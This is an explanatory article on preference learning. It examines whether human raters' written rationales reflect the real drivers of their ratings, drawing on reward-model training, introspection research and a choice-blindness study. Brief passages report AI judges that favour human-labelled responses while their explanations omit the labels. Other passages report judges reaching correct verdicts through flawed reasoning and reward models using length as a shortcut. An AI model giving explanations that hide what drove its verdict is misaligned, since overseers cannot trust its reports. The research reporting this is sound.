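# Written rationales from human raters as a distorted signal in preference learning

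## How preference learning uses ratings and written rationales

Preference learning is a family of methods for training AI models on people's judgements of which output is better. Developers use it for qualities that no program can check, such as whether a story holds a reader's interest or an explanation suits a beginner. Most chatbots go through some form of it after their initial training on large amounts of text. The methods rely mainly on ratings, in which a rater chooses between two responses or scores a single one. Some developers also ask the rater to write a rationale, a sentence or two explaining the rating. Rationales are now used for training too, so it matters whether they describe what actually led to the rating.

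### From a choice to a trained model

A language model writes two or more responses to a prompt (a user's question or instruction), and a rater judges them. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected two kinds of rating for the same responses: a score from 1 to 7 for each response alone, and a choice between two responses side by side, with "equal" as a third option. The scores and choices were inconsistent for 58% of 500 pairs with human ratings. Some of these disagreements are probably ties, since a tie in one format and a preference in the other counts as a disagreement. But in at least some cases, raters gave denser responses higher scores when judging them alone and favored accuracy when comparing two directly. The rating format therefore affects which features influence a rating, even before raters are asked to explain it.

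Raters cannot judge everything a model will later write, so developers use the collected ratings to train a reward model. This is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the reward, for a prompt and a response. The standard link between rewards and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

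Here r(A) and r(B) are the two rewards, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference between them into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give 50%. A difference of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Adding ten to every reward doesn't change the probability, because it depends only on the difference.

Training adjusts the reward model to assign high probability to the raters' actual choices. For each comparison, it reduces the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If it scores 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31, and the gradient with respect to the score difference is nearly three times as large.

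In the last step, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Bansal and colleagues used a variant that takes less computation, which samples several responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct against a reward model built from their raters' choices. Llama's score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests, rose from 62.4 to 87.0.

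The formula uses two responses and the rater's choice between them, but not the rater's reasons. Any feature that helps predict choices can therefore raise the reward, whether or not the rater would defend it as a reason for the choice.

### Why developers ask for reasons

One reason to collect written rationales is to make preference data easier to interpret, since a developer cannot easily tell from choices alone whether raters were penalizing factual errors or untidy formatting. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) gave this reason for collecting written justifications in *HelpSteer2-Preference*.

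Written rationales may also help with quality control. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, state that raters who must give reasons weigh the context more carefully and produce more reliable ratings. This is plausible, and a supervisor can probably spot a careless rater more easily from a paragraph than from a bare choice, but the evidence is thin. HelpSteer3-Preference, one of the works they cite, attributes its raters' high agreement to strict recruitment, the removal of underperforming raters and the filtering of outlying ratings, and does not credit the written reasons. A direct test would compare raters who write reasons with similar raters who don't.

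Written rationales can also carry more information than ratings. A choice between two responses carries at most one bit, and a rating on a six-step scale from "much better" to "much worse" carries at most about 2.6 bits. A rationale such as "Response A exceeds the character limit" names a specific fault.

The shortage of information matters most for generative judges, which are reward models that write a comparison of the responses before or after giving a verdict. Training usually rewards such a judge for matching the rater's verdict. Since there are only two possible verdicts, the judge can match it by luck or a shortcut. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, contrasted this with mathematics, where bad reasoning seldom leads to the right answer. When Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet compared responses, flawed critiques accompanied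 correct verdicts at rates of 26% and 34%, respectively.

Rewarding a model only for correct verdicts can make its reasoning worse. In *R-Align* (2026), such training raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on HelpSteer3 data from 74.1% to 75.5%. But the share of its correct verdicts that rested on misaligned reasoning rose from 40.0% to 46.9%, so fewer of its verdicts were both correct and well argued.

In the figures for Gemini and Claude, "flawed" means that the judge's critique had too little in common with the human one. The figures therefore measure bad reasoning only to the extent that the raters wrote down good reasons.

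### Four uses of a rationale

The most direct way to use written rationales is to train a judge to imitate them. The developer gives the judge the prompt and the two responses and trains it to reproduce the rater's text word by word, ending in a verdict such as "Response 1 is better". Wang and colleagues trained a judge of this kind on HelpSteer2-Preference. Because every word of the rationale counts towards the loss, the judge learns how raters explain their choices as well as which responses they choose.

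Rationales can also be evidence of which features should carry weight. Wang and colleagues searched the HelpSteer3 rationales for words associated with particular qualities, counting "accurate" or "missing", for example, as a mention of correctness. They found that 49.4% of rationales mentioned correctness, 49.5% mentioned coherence and clarity, and 31.2% mentioned length and detail. They used these counts to describe their raters' preferences. Using them as weights would require assuming that the qualities raters name most often are the ones that influence their preferences most.

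The counts also depend on the conditions under which raters wrote. Correctness words appear in 67.7% of the older HelpSteer2 rationales, which are more than twice as long. Words about length and detail are more common in the coding portion of HelpSteer3 (38.0%), which the team attributes to instructions to check whether the code had enough comments.

Rationales can supply the raw material for written principles or scoring rubrics. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, started from 12,000 comparisons with human critiques. An external language model turned each critique into a rubric, a list of points that a sound comparison of those two responses should cover. A second model learned to write such rubrics from the prompt and responses alone, and a third learned to check a judge's critique against them, marking each point as matched, missing or incorrect. With m, u and e as the numbers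 of points under those three marks, the critique's score is

2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that matches three points, omits one and gets one wrong scores 6/9, or 0.67. A misstated point lowers the score more than an omitted one. The judge receives this score as a bonus only when its verdict is also correct.

Li and colleagues then applied the rubric writer to 48,000 further comparisons that had choices but no critiques. A habit in the original explanations could therefore spread to comparisons that nobody explained. The reward used on those 48,000 partly discourages this, because the rubric writer earns it when its rubrics score critiques with correct verdicts above critiques with wrong ones. A rubric that tracked only what raters like to say, and nothing that separates the responses they chose, would earn little reward.

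Lastly, a human rationale can serve as a reference answer for testing a judge model. In Wang and colleagues' MetaJudge system, GPT-5 splits the rationale into separate points, the judge lists its own reasons, and another model pairs the two lists one to one. The judge's score, called rationale consistency, is the average share of human points that it recovers.

One example is a request for advertisements of at most 100 characters. The human rater wrote that response A left out the product's name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit, and that response B left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both reached the rater's verdict, but only o3 gave any of the rater's four reasons, and it gave three. The smaller o3-mini praised B's emoji and its heading "Under 100 Characters" without checking the length of the text. The human rationale seems informative here, because it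 identified facts about the responses, such as A's length.

In training, MetaJudge's reward is a score for matching the rater's reasons multiplied by a score for the verdict, so a correct verdict with no matching reasons earns nothing. GPT-5 splits each rationale into points, keeping concrete ones and discarding generic subjective remarks, so it would drop a rater's honest "I just liked it more." A judge also gets no credit for naming a feature that swayed the rater if the rater never wrote it down.

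Wang and colleagues, who reward similarity between a judge's critique and the human one, offer some evidence that human critiques make useful references. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on 49 critiques that they had labelled as correct or incorrect. It classified 92% of them correctly when it compared them with the main points of the human critique, and 73% when it assessed them directly. The sample is small, but two weaker models also did better with the comparison.

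### Public datasets with human rationales

Large public sets of human rationales are scarce. NVIDIA describes HelpSteer2-Preference, released in October 2024, as the first open general-purpose preference dataset with human-written justifications. Its successor from March 2025, HelpSteer3-Preference, is more than four times as large, with 40,476 comparisons: 18,638 on general tasks, 8,857 on code, 8,063 in languages other than English, and 4,918 on science and mathematics. More than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions took part. Three to five of them judged each pair independently, and each wrote a justification of 10 to 50 words. The PRISM dataset of 2024 instead links participants' survey answers about what they value to their ratings of live conversations.

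The MetaJudge work added two smaller datasets. HelpSteer3-Atomic presents a sample of HelpSteer3 rationales as separate points. For CW-Atomic, new raters judged 350 pieces of creative writing and listed their reasons point by point. The final dataset contains the 207 cases on which three raters agreed.

In some datasets, a model wrote the rationales. UltraFeedback (2023) contains a rationale for each score, but GPT-4 produced both. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025), people made the choices, and GPT-4o was given each choice and proposed the reasons. Such rationales may be good guesses about people, but they cannot show what raters say about themselves.

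Most preference data still includes no written reasons. In October 2026 Li and colleagues used only the choices from HH-RLHF, Tulu 3, LitBench and several other well-known collections, and took all their human critiques from HelpSteer3. Both 2026 teams that use human critiques to grade a judge's reasoning also used HelpSteer3. Much of what researchers know about training on rationales therefore depends on a single collection effort, which used one set of guidelines and raters from two companies.

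### A longer answer and two words

Suppose a user asks why bread rises, and a rater compares two responses. One is three sentences long and the other is three paragraphs long. Neither contains an obvious mistake. The rater picks the longer one and writes "more accurate" as the rationale.

The rater may have noticed a true and relevant detail that only the longer response included. The extra paragraphs may have made the response sound expert, which the rater sincerely took for accuracy. Or the rater may have liked having more to read and chosen a word that an employer would approve of.

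Response length could plausibly distort raters' judgments. Wang and colleagues tested a reward model they had trained on the English part of HelpSteer3. It scored a good short response above a flawed short one 84.6% of the time, but only 59.8% of the time when the flawed response was longer. This does not prove that the raters favored longer responses too, since longer responses may have been better on average in the training data, and the reward model could have learned to use length as a shortcut. Their reward model for other languages lost only 6.4 points in the same test. Bansal and colleagues found no discernible difference in length between the responses their human raters preferred and the ones they rejected, although a cap of 128 tokens (word fragments) per response left little room for one.

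In all three versions of the bread example, the rating and the rationale are the same. A judge trained to imitate the rationale learns to write "more accurate" about the longer response. A keyword count adds one to its tally for correctness, and a rubric based on the rationale gains an item about factual accuracy. A system that uses the rationale as a reference answer gives no credit to a critique that names length, even if the rater chose the response for its length. An ordinary reward model receives only the fact that the rater preferred the longer response.

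## What a rationale can report: a driver, an impression or a justification

The rater who wrote "more accurate" about the longer answer on bread could have been reporting a driver, an impression or a justification. A driver is a feature of the response that changed the rating, whether or not the rater knows it. An impression is something the rater sensed while reading, such as that the response was accurate. A justification is a consideration that supports the rating, even if it played no part in producing it.

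Drivers, impressions and justifications call for different evidence. A researcher can test whether length was a driver by changing only the length and checking whether the ratings change. An impression exists only in the rater's mind, so the rater is the best source of evidence about it. Whether a justification holds doesn't depend on the rater's mind, so a supervisor can check whether the longer answer is more accurate and whether the question calls for accuracy.

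Philosophers of action use a similar division. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes reasons that favor an action, considerations in light of which a person acts, and reasons that explain the action. In one example, a finance minister introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason to introduce it, but the minister may be acting to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. If so, when she tells the public about obesity, she gives a sound justification but hides her motive.

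In another of its examples, which involves no dishonesty, someone vacuums early in the morning and sees two reasons to do so: there will be no time later, and the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbor. A person can hold both reasons and act on only one. Likewise, a rater may notice that a response is both more accurate and friendlier, think that both count in its favor, and be swayed only by the friendliness. If the rater then writes "more accurate" as the rationale, it is true of the response and a sincere statement of the rater's standards, but wrong as an account of what produced the rating.

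A driver may never enter the rater's reasoning. Knobe and Malle discuss a mother who punishes her son. Her reason could be that he broke the window. Her being a tyrant may also help explain the punishment, but she would not have reasoned from her own tyranny to the need to punish him. A response's length can likewise influence a rater who never thinks "this one is longer, so it is better."

### A long answer, a flattering answer and a joke

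When a rater calls a long answer "informative", the word most likely describes an impression, and length may be the driver behind it. The word also justifies the rating if the extra paragraphs add information, for example by explaining how yeast produces gas, but not if they repeat the first paragraph. Length is hard to test as a driver because nobody can lengthen an answer without also changing its content. Padding, for example, makes the writing worse.

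Flattery makes it easier to test what drove a rating. Suppose a user asks for comments on a business plan, the response praises the user's vision before giving advice, and the rater calls it "helpful". A researcher can delete only the praise, and if ratings fall, the praise was a driver. "Helpful" may still be the rater's sincere impression, since encouragement can feel like help. But unless the user wanted encouragement, only the advice can justify calling the response helpful.

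When a rater calls a response "engaging" because of a joke, the driver and the impression are close together. The rater probably knows that the joke was responsible and could have written "the joke made me laugh". "Engaging" is vague rather than misleading, but a developer reading it can't tell whether the rater liked the joke, a vivid example or the short sentences. As a justification, it is a better reason to prefer a wedding toast than a set of dosage instructions. The distinction between driver and impression isn't always sharp, because "funny" is itself an impression, and even a researcher may struggle to isolate the timing and wording that produced it.

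### From cue to impression to rating

In 1955 the psychologist Kenneth Hammond applied Egon Brunswik's lens model, developed to study visual perception, to the judgments of clinicians. This gave researchers a way to map how features lead to judgments. In the model, people often cannot observe what they are judging, so they infer it from observable but only partly reliable cues. A forecaster, for example, infers tomorrow's weather from today's temperature and rainfall. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) compares the cues to a lens through which the person views the object.

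The full model describes how strongly each cue is related to the truth and how strongly it is related to the person's judgment. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, describe an early test in which ten clinicians estimated the IQs of 78 patients from their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. Hammond fitted a weighted sum of cues to each clinician's judgments of 39 patients. The sums predicted the clinicians' judgments of the other 39 with a median correlation of 0.85. The clinicians differed in the cues they used, and some relied on cues that did not predict IQ.

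Preference rating often resembles a second study from Hammond's group, in which clinicians judged how patients would respond to surgical anesthesia. The researchers had no record of the outcomes, so they could model only how the clinicians used cues, not how well those cues predicted the patients' responses. Raters' judgments can sometimes be checked, as when a response makes a factual claim about yeast, but no answer key shows which of two bedtime stories is better. Developers can still estimate which cues move the ratings of such stories, but the ratings don't show whether the raters were right to use them.

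The common version of the model links cues directly to judgments. Scherer (1978), in *Personality inference from voice quality*, also measured the impressions in between. He scrambled recordings of 24 American men so that listeners could hear the voice but not follow the words. Six phoneticians rated physical properties such as loudness and creak. Ten untrained listeners described the voices on everyday scales such as "sharp" and "gloomy", and nine others judged the speakers' personalities. Louder voices sounded sharper to the untrained listeners, and the personality judges tended to rate men with sharp voices as extroverted. A judge who explained a rating by saying "he sounded sharp" would have truthfully reported an impression without mentioning loudness.

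The rationale "It was more informative" can work in the same way. The response's length makes it seem more informative, and that impression raises the rating. The rater truthfully reports the impression but doesn't mention the length that produced it.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found signs of this path in PRISM, whose participants rated several models' responses to the same prompt. After each conversation, participants scored their preferred response on seven qualities, then scored how much each quality had been a reason for choosing it. They perceived longer responses as more factual and informative, and responses with lists and headings as more helpful. These associations were small, at 0.09 and 0.07 standard deviations of perceived quality per standard deviation of the feature. The number of figures and capitalized words per 100 words, a rough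 measure of factual density, had almost no association with perceived factuality (0.01). These results don't show that participants mistook length for content, because at equal density a longer response contains more facts.

The participants' reasons followed their impressions much more closely than the text's measured features. For each standard deviation of perceived quality, the matching reason rose by 0.55 standard deviations. In the same analysis, the corresponding figure was 0.026 for length and averaged 0.013 for text features designed to match the qualities.

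The survey's design probably widened this gap. Participants scored their reasons on fixed scales, none of which concerned length. After making the choice, they scored their impressions and reasons together, in similar words. Chen and colleagues accept that shared wording or reconstruction after the choice could explain some of the match. If a participant liked a response and then rated it highly on everything, the impression of informativeness came after the judgment and did not cause it.

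Even a genuine impression may account for only part of a cue's effect. In one analysis of how listeners judged extroversion with some accuracy, Scherer included vocal effort as the cue and "gloomy" as the only impression. The path from effort through gloominess accounted for 16% of the correlation between the listeners' judgments and those of people who knew the speakers, and the direct path from effort to the listeners' judgments accounted for another 36%. Scherer took such direct paths as a sign that the researcher had failed to measure some other impression. The percentages are rough because they come from only 24 voices, but the same could happen with text. A long response might seem informative and also seem to have taken effort, and the rater might write down only the first impression.

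### Four ways a driver goes missing

Suppose length did influence the bread rater, who still wrote "more accurate" as the rationale. The simplest explanation is that the rater did not notice the effect of length. Experiments on self-knowledge can test how often people miss such influences. If the rater made up the reason afterwards and believed it, the rationale is a confabulation, a sincere explanation that does not describe what produced the judgment. If the length made the response seem accurate, and that impression raised the rating, the rationale is incomplete but describes a real step in the judgment.

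Alternatively, the rater may have noticed that length affected their judgment and left this out of the rationale, perhaps because the guidelines say that longer is not better or because a supervisor might read the form. This is the only one of the four sources of distortion that requires the rater to conceal something.

The rater may also have described length with an approved word, writing "thorough" one day and "accurate" the next without feeling that either was untrue. The limits of the available vocabulary make this more likely. Scherer observed that untrained listeners usually have no word for a creaky voice and will probably settle for an available label, such as "harsh". His listeners did tend to rate creaky voices as harsh (a correlation of 0.44). He added that a researcher's ready-made categories make the problem worse. Rating guidelines that list correctness, clarity and helpfulness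 could plausibly do the same.

Finally, some drivers are hard to put into words. A rater may respond to the rhythm of a paragraph but be able to write only "it flows better". Hammond thought that clinicians had trouble communicating their judgments because cues substitute for one another. For example, two patients may show the same problem through different symptoms. A rater may similarly infer care from a well-chosen example in one response and from a clean layout in the next, so no single feature explains the ratings. Dhami and Mumpower report that people are better at picking out their own pattern of cue weights from a set of alternatives than at stating it, which suggests that they know some of what they leave out but find it hard to express.

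The four sources call for different remedies. Anonymity might help when a rater is withholding a reason for their rating, but it would not help when the rater never noticed the reason.

### A simple reporting model

A reporting model is an explicit assumption about how likely a rater is to name a feature that moved the rating. The version below is an illustration with invented numbers. It assumes that raters name a feature in proportion to three quantities multiplied together:

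mentions of a feature ∝ contribution × chance of noticing × willingness to state it

A feature's contribution is the amount it adds to the difference in reward between the two responses, on the scale of the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose one response is longer, more accurate and friendlier than the other, and these advantages contribute 1.2, 0.6 and 0.4. The total is 2.2, so the rater chooses that response about 90% of the time.

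| Feature | Contribution | Share of contribution | Noticing | Willingness | Product | Share of stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.2 | 55% | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.144 | 19% |
| Accuracy | 0.6 | 27% | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.540 | 73% |
| Friendliness | 0.4 | 18% | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.060 | 8% |

Length contributes more than half of the difference but makes up less than a fifth of the stated reasons. Accuracy contributes half as much as length, but raters mention it almost four times as often. The raters in this example are all telling the truth, since accuracy did help the response win. But a developer who used the stated shares as weights would rank accuracy far above length, even though length contributed twice as much.

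The model has no separate term for features that are hard to put into words. Adding one would mean multiplying by one more probability, which would not change the argument below.

### Why rationales alone cannot recover the weights

Suppose that for a second rater, accuracy contributes 1.2 and length 0.6. This rater both notices and is willing to report length 24% of the time and accuracy 45% of the time. Multiplying each contribution by its reporting rate gives 0.144 for length and 0.540 for accuracy, the same as for the first rater. If friendliness is unchanged, the two raters produce the same mix of stated reasons, although length matters twice as much as accuracy to the first rater and half as much to the second.

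Collecting more rationales would not separate a reason's weight from the chance that raters report it. A million rationales would give a very precise estimate of the product of the two, but a heavily weighted reason that raters seldom report can have the same product as a lightly weighted one that they report often. To infer weights from stated reasons, a developer has to know or assume the reporting chances.

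Ratings avoid this problem because the reporting chances do not affect which response a rater picks. If two responses differ only in length, by the same amount as in the table, the first rater picks the longer one 77% of the time and the second rater 65%. If they differ only in accuracy, the percentages swap. A developer who sees enough such choices can infer the weights without the rationales.

This works only if the features vary independently. If every longer response is also more accurate by the matching amount, both raters choose it 86% of the time, and only the sum of the two weights can be estimated from their choices. Pairs in which the longer response is less accurate are the informative ones, because the first rater picks the longer response 65% of the time and the second only 35%. Lens-model research faces the same difficulty. Dhami and Mumpower explain that a judge with the wrong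 weights can still look well informed if the cues are strongly correlated.

Changing a feature deliberately is the surest way to make it vary independently. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) did this with AI judges rather than human raters. Before each response, the experimenters inserted a sentence stating, for example, that a human or a language model had written it. They then swapped these labels without changing the responses, so any systematic shift in the verdicts had to come from the labels. The judges favored responses with the human label over those with the AI label, but their explanations almost never mentioned either, so the explanations alone would have suggested that the labels had no effect.

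Once a developer has weights from the ratings, they can estimate how readily raters report each feature by dividing its share of the stated reasons by its share of the contribution. In the table, raters are 7.5 times as likely to report accuracy as length for the same contribution. This measure does not separate how often raters notice a feature from how willing they are to report it. A reporting chance of 0.12 for length could mean that raters notice it 30% of the time and admit it in 40% of those cases, or that they notice it 60% of the time and admit it in 20%.

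All of this assumes that contributions are additive. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), which applies the lens-model approach to data labeling, reviews evidence that additive models usually fit human judgments well, though people differ considerably in their weights. A good fit doesn't prove that raters add cues in their heads, and Hammond later regretted overemphasizing this kind of model. If length helps only when a response is accurate, length has no single weight to recover. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that a cue's importance may then be impossible to assess.

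### When one feature appears under another's name

So far the model allows raters to name a driver or leave it out, but not to report it as something else. To include translation, let T(j, k) be the rate at which a contribution from feature j appears in rationales under the name of feature k. Mentions of k are then proportional to a sum over all the features:

mentions of k ∝ Σ contribution(j) × T(j, k)

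When j and k are the same feature, T is the product of noticing and willingness, as before. The other entries describe translation between features. Three features now involve nine rates instead of three, so it is even harder to infer the weights from the rationales alone.

Suppose that longer responses give raters an impression of accuracy, so that half of the unreported contribution of length appears in their rationales as "accurate". The unreported part is 1.2 − 0.144 = 1.056, and half of it is 0.528, which raises mentions of accuracy from 0.540 to 1.068. Length then makes up 11% of stated reasons, accuracy 84% and friendliness 5%, and about half of the mentions of accuracy are due to length.

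Translation also makes the obvious correction fail. A developer who knew that raters report accuracy 90% of the time would divide 1.068 by 0.9 and conclude that accuracy contributed about 1.19, roughly twice the true figure. Knowing how often raters omit a feature is not enough if they also use its name for something else.

Researchers can distinguish translation from silence by using pairs of equally accurate responses. In the simple model, accuracy doesn't affect the choice within such a pair, so no rater should give it as a reason. With translation, some raters will still call the longer response "more accurate", and more will do so as the difference in length grows. The test requires an independent check of the facts, which Chen and colleagues did not have. Their finding that longer responses seemed more factual is therefore consistent with translation, but also with the longer responses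 actually being more factual.

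## What raters can and cannot report about their own judgements

The reporting-model example used an invented figure of 30% for the chance that a rater notices the effect of length. Psychologists have argued for half a century about how well people can identify what influences their own judgments, and much of the argument goes back to a 1977 paper.

### Nisbett and Wilson's argument

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argues that people who explain a judgment are usually guessing at its cause, although they feel they are looking inward. Its first premise is that people can know what they saw and what they chose and still be wrong about how one affected the other.

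The best-known evidence comes from a study presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passersby chose the best-quality pair from four pairs of nylon stockings and explained their choice. The pairs were identical. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewer asked directly whether position could have had an effect, virtually everyone said no.

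People also make the opposite mistake and name features that had no effect. In another of the studies, 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some read a version without the description of the baby's messy crib. Removing the description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact that students reported, yet 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. The reporting model does not include this error, but real raters may mention a feature only because it sounds like it would matter.

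People sometimes reverse cause and effect when they explain their judgements. Students watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent and acted warmly in one version and coldly in the other. Most of those who saw the cold version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms irritating, and said that this had lowered their opinion of him. But his accent and appearance were essentially the same in both versions, so the dislike must have come first. Similarly, a rater could dislike a response, judge it less accurate as a result, and then give inaccuracy as the reason for disliking it.

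The second premise is that people draw these explanations from shared beliefs about what usually causes what. When Nisbett and Wilson described the experiments to people who had not taken part, those people predicted much the same influences that the participants had reported, including the wrong ones. Nisbett and Bellows found the same agreement in a larger experiment on judgements of a job applicant. Nisbett and Wilson inferred that participants and outsiders were both relying on these shared beliefs. Someone who explains why they enjoyed a party may be answering the general question of why people enjoy parties, after a quick check for obvious exceptions, such as an enemy being there.

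A person's explanation of their own judgement can be correct without coming from self-observation, because a common belief about what causes such judgements may happen to fit the case. Nisbett and Wilson expected explanations to be accurate when the real cause is noticeable and plausible and few other causes seem plausible. They also expected fairly accurate explanations from people whose profession has taught them explicit rules, such as car mechanics and university admissions officers.

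By the same logic, raters should be good at explaining a low rating for a wrong date or for code that doesn't run, especially if the guidelines tell them to check for these. They should be very bad at reporting the effects of position, or of the response they read just before, because these seem like absurd reasons for liking something. Few raters would write that an answer looked good because the previous two were terrible. Length is somewhere in between, because it is easy to see but an odd reason to call an answer accurate.

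### Objections to the argument

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged several weaknesses in their evidence. They had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' explanations. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. A manipulated feature may also have been only one of several causes, so a person who named a different cause could have been right.

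In 1978 Smith and Miller replied, in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, that the theory was impossible to falsify. Nisbett and Wilson had proposed that people show real self-insight only when their explanations are more accurate than an outsider's predictions. But they also wrote that people who beat outsiders do so because they know private facts, such as how they reacted in the past, and not because they can observe the process. It is hard to see what result would then count against the theory. Smith and Miller also objected to the statistical tests used in Nisbett and Bellows's experiment, reanalyzed the data, and found clear evidence that participants had some access to their own mental processes.

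They also complained that Nisbett and Wilson had defined causes in a way that made them inaccessible to participants. An experimenter learns what a manipulation did by comparing groups, but each participant usually sees only one version. Nihm, in *Self-reports on mental processes*, similarly criticized psychologists for concluding that people who fail to identify the manipulated variable don't understand their own behavior. Raters who compare two responses are better placed than those participants, because they can see that one response is longer. Comparing responses side by side also makes it easier to spot omissions, which Nisbett and Wilson expected people to overlook.

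Other critics have questioned whether position explains the shoppers' choices. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, pointed out that shoppers may have compared the stockings one after another, from left to right. If a shopper's rule was to switch to the next pair unless it seemed worse, position mattered only because it set the order. The shopper could then truthfully report the comparison and deny caring about position. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) raises the separate problem of demand characteristics, which are cues that lead participants to behave as they think the experimenter expects. The philosophical paper *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the causes of a decision differ from the process of deciding, so ignorance of the causes does not show that people are bad at introspecting on the process.

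These defenses of the shoppers are reasonable, but they don't help a developer who needs to know what caused the choice. A shopper may describe the comparison accurately and still choose the right-hand pair because of its position.

### When explanations are reliable

Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* that people can accurately report information they were paying attention to, provided they still remember it. When asked about something they never attended to, they have to infer an answer, which may be wrong. This explains many of Nisbett and Wilson's results without implying that people are generally unable to report their thoughts.

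Specific details can help distinguish better rationales from worse ones. Suppose someone solves a puzzle and says that they used subgoals. They could easily say this without remembering any. But if they immediately describe particular subgoals that fit the puzzle, it is much harder to explain how they could do so without having used them. The rationale "more accurate" is like the general claim about using subgoals. "Response A exceeds the character limit" at least shows that the rater noticed the limit, although it doesn't show how much the limit affected the rating.

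Written rationales have two disadvantages on this account. Raters usually write them after the judgment, when they may have forgotten some of it, and have to give reasons, which Ericsson and Simon listed among the things people often cannot retrieve directly. In *The validity of verbal protocols*, Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) found substantial forgetting or fabrication in explanations given after each of four tasks. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) reports that people who thought aloud while making decisions produced more material, and more insight into the steps involved, than people who described their thinking afterwards.

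The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are attending to, what they are sensing and how they evaluate things, and they called this knowledge of content as opposed to process. A developer therefore has fairly good grounds for believing raters about their impressions and the facts they noticed, which are content, but much weaker grounds for believing them about what caused those impressions, which is process.

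### Choice blindness

The stocking study shows that position influenced shoppers as a group, but it cannot show which shoppers would have chosen differently if the stockings had been in another order. A different method can identify individual explanations that must be wrong.

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues introduced the choice blindness experiment in 2005. Participants looked at photographs of two faces and chose the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked them to explain the choice, but on some trials secretly swapped in the other photograph. According to Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), participants noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time and gave detailed, confident explanations for choices they had not made. If a participant praises a feature that only the rejected face had, that feature cannot be the reason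 for the original choice.

Wu adapted the method to AI feedback. Fifty people recruited through the research platform Prolific each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset. They read the context and both responses side by side, then chose the better one. Less than a second later, a new page showed a single response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and participants were asked to justify the choice. On four trials, the page showed the response they had rejected. Participants also justified six of their ordinary choices for comparison.

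Participants detected 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 detected none. When participants missed a swap, their justifications were indistinguishable from the genuine ones in length and timing, so a developer who screened rationales by word count or writing time would not have caught them.

Wu then sorted the justifications by which response their content matched:

| What the justification matched | Number | Share | Example |
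|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing specific to either response | 71 | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |
| The response originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% | "It went into further details on what Columbus wanted to do" |
| The swapped response on the page | 42 | 21.0% | "It provides a clear list of steps" |
| The participant reported the swap | 18 | 9.0% | "This is not the answer I selected" |

The clearest confabulations are the 42 that matched the swapped response. In one case, a participant was asked why Lucifer is called the "morning star" and chose a response that linked the name to the planet Venus. The page then displayed the rejected response in its place, which said that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant praised this incorrect answer as "specific and accurate information".

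But the justifications make raters look better than the headline figure of 91% undetected does. Of the 111 undetected justifications that Wu could match to a response, 69 (62%) matched the original, which was no longer on the screen. These participants had evidently read the response they chose and remembered something about it, even though they didn't object to the swap. This doesn't prove that the remembered feature influenced their choice, but it does show that many rationales preserve something from the original reading, even when the rater is shown the wrong response.

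Participants can also notice a swap without reporting it. Eleven participants objected at least once, and nine others never objected but described the manipulation in a final questionnaire. Some may have assumed they had clicked the wrong button. Wu recruited only people with approval rates of at least 95%, and such workers might avoid objecting in order to protect their records. Wu argues that participants' wish to meet the experimenter's expectations cannot explain the effect.

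The study is a small preprint, and several features of its design probably made swaps easier to miss. The justification page showed only one response, whereas professional rating tools often show both. Preferences may also have been weak, since participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, and a person who chose almost at random has little to remember. The responses were short, and the selection rule excluded only pairs with nearly identical wording, so some pairs could have shared much of their text.

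There are smaller problems with the numbers. Wu's 95% confidence interval for undetected swaps, 86.2% to 94.2%, is probably too narrow because it treats the 200 trials as independent, although they came from 50 people and the detections were concentrated in a few of them. Language models first sorted the justifications, and Wu checked the results manually, but distinguishing "generic" from "matches the swapped response" must sometimes have required judgment. A second round of checks moved 13 justifications out of, or within, the group that the models had first matched to the swapped response.

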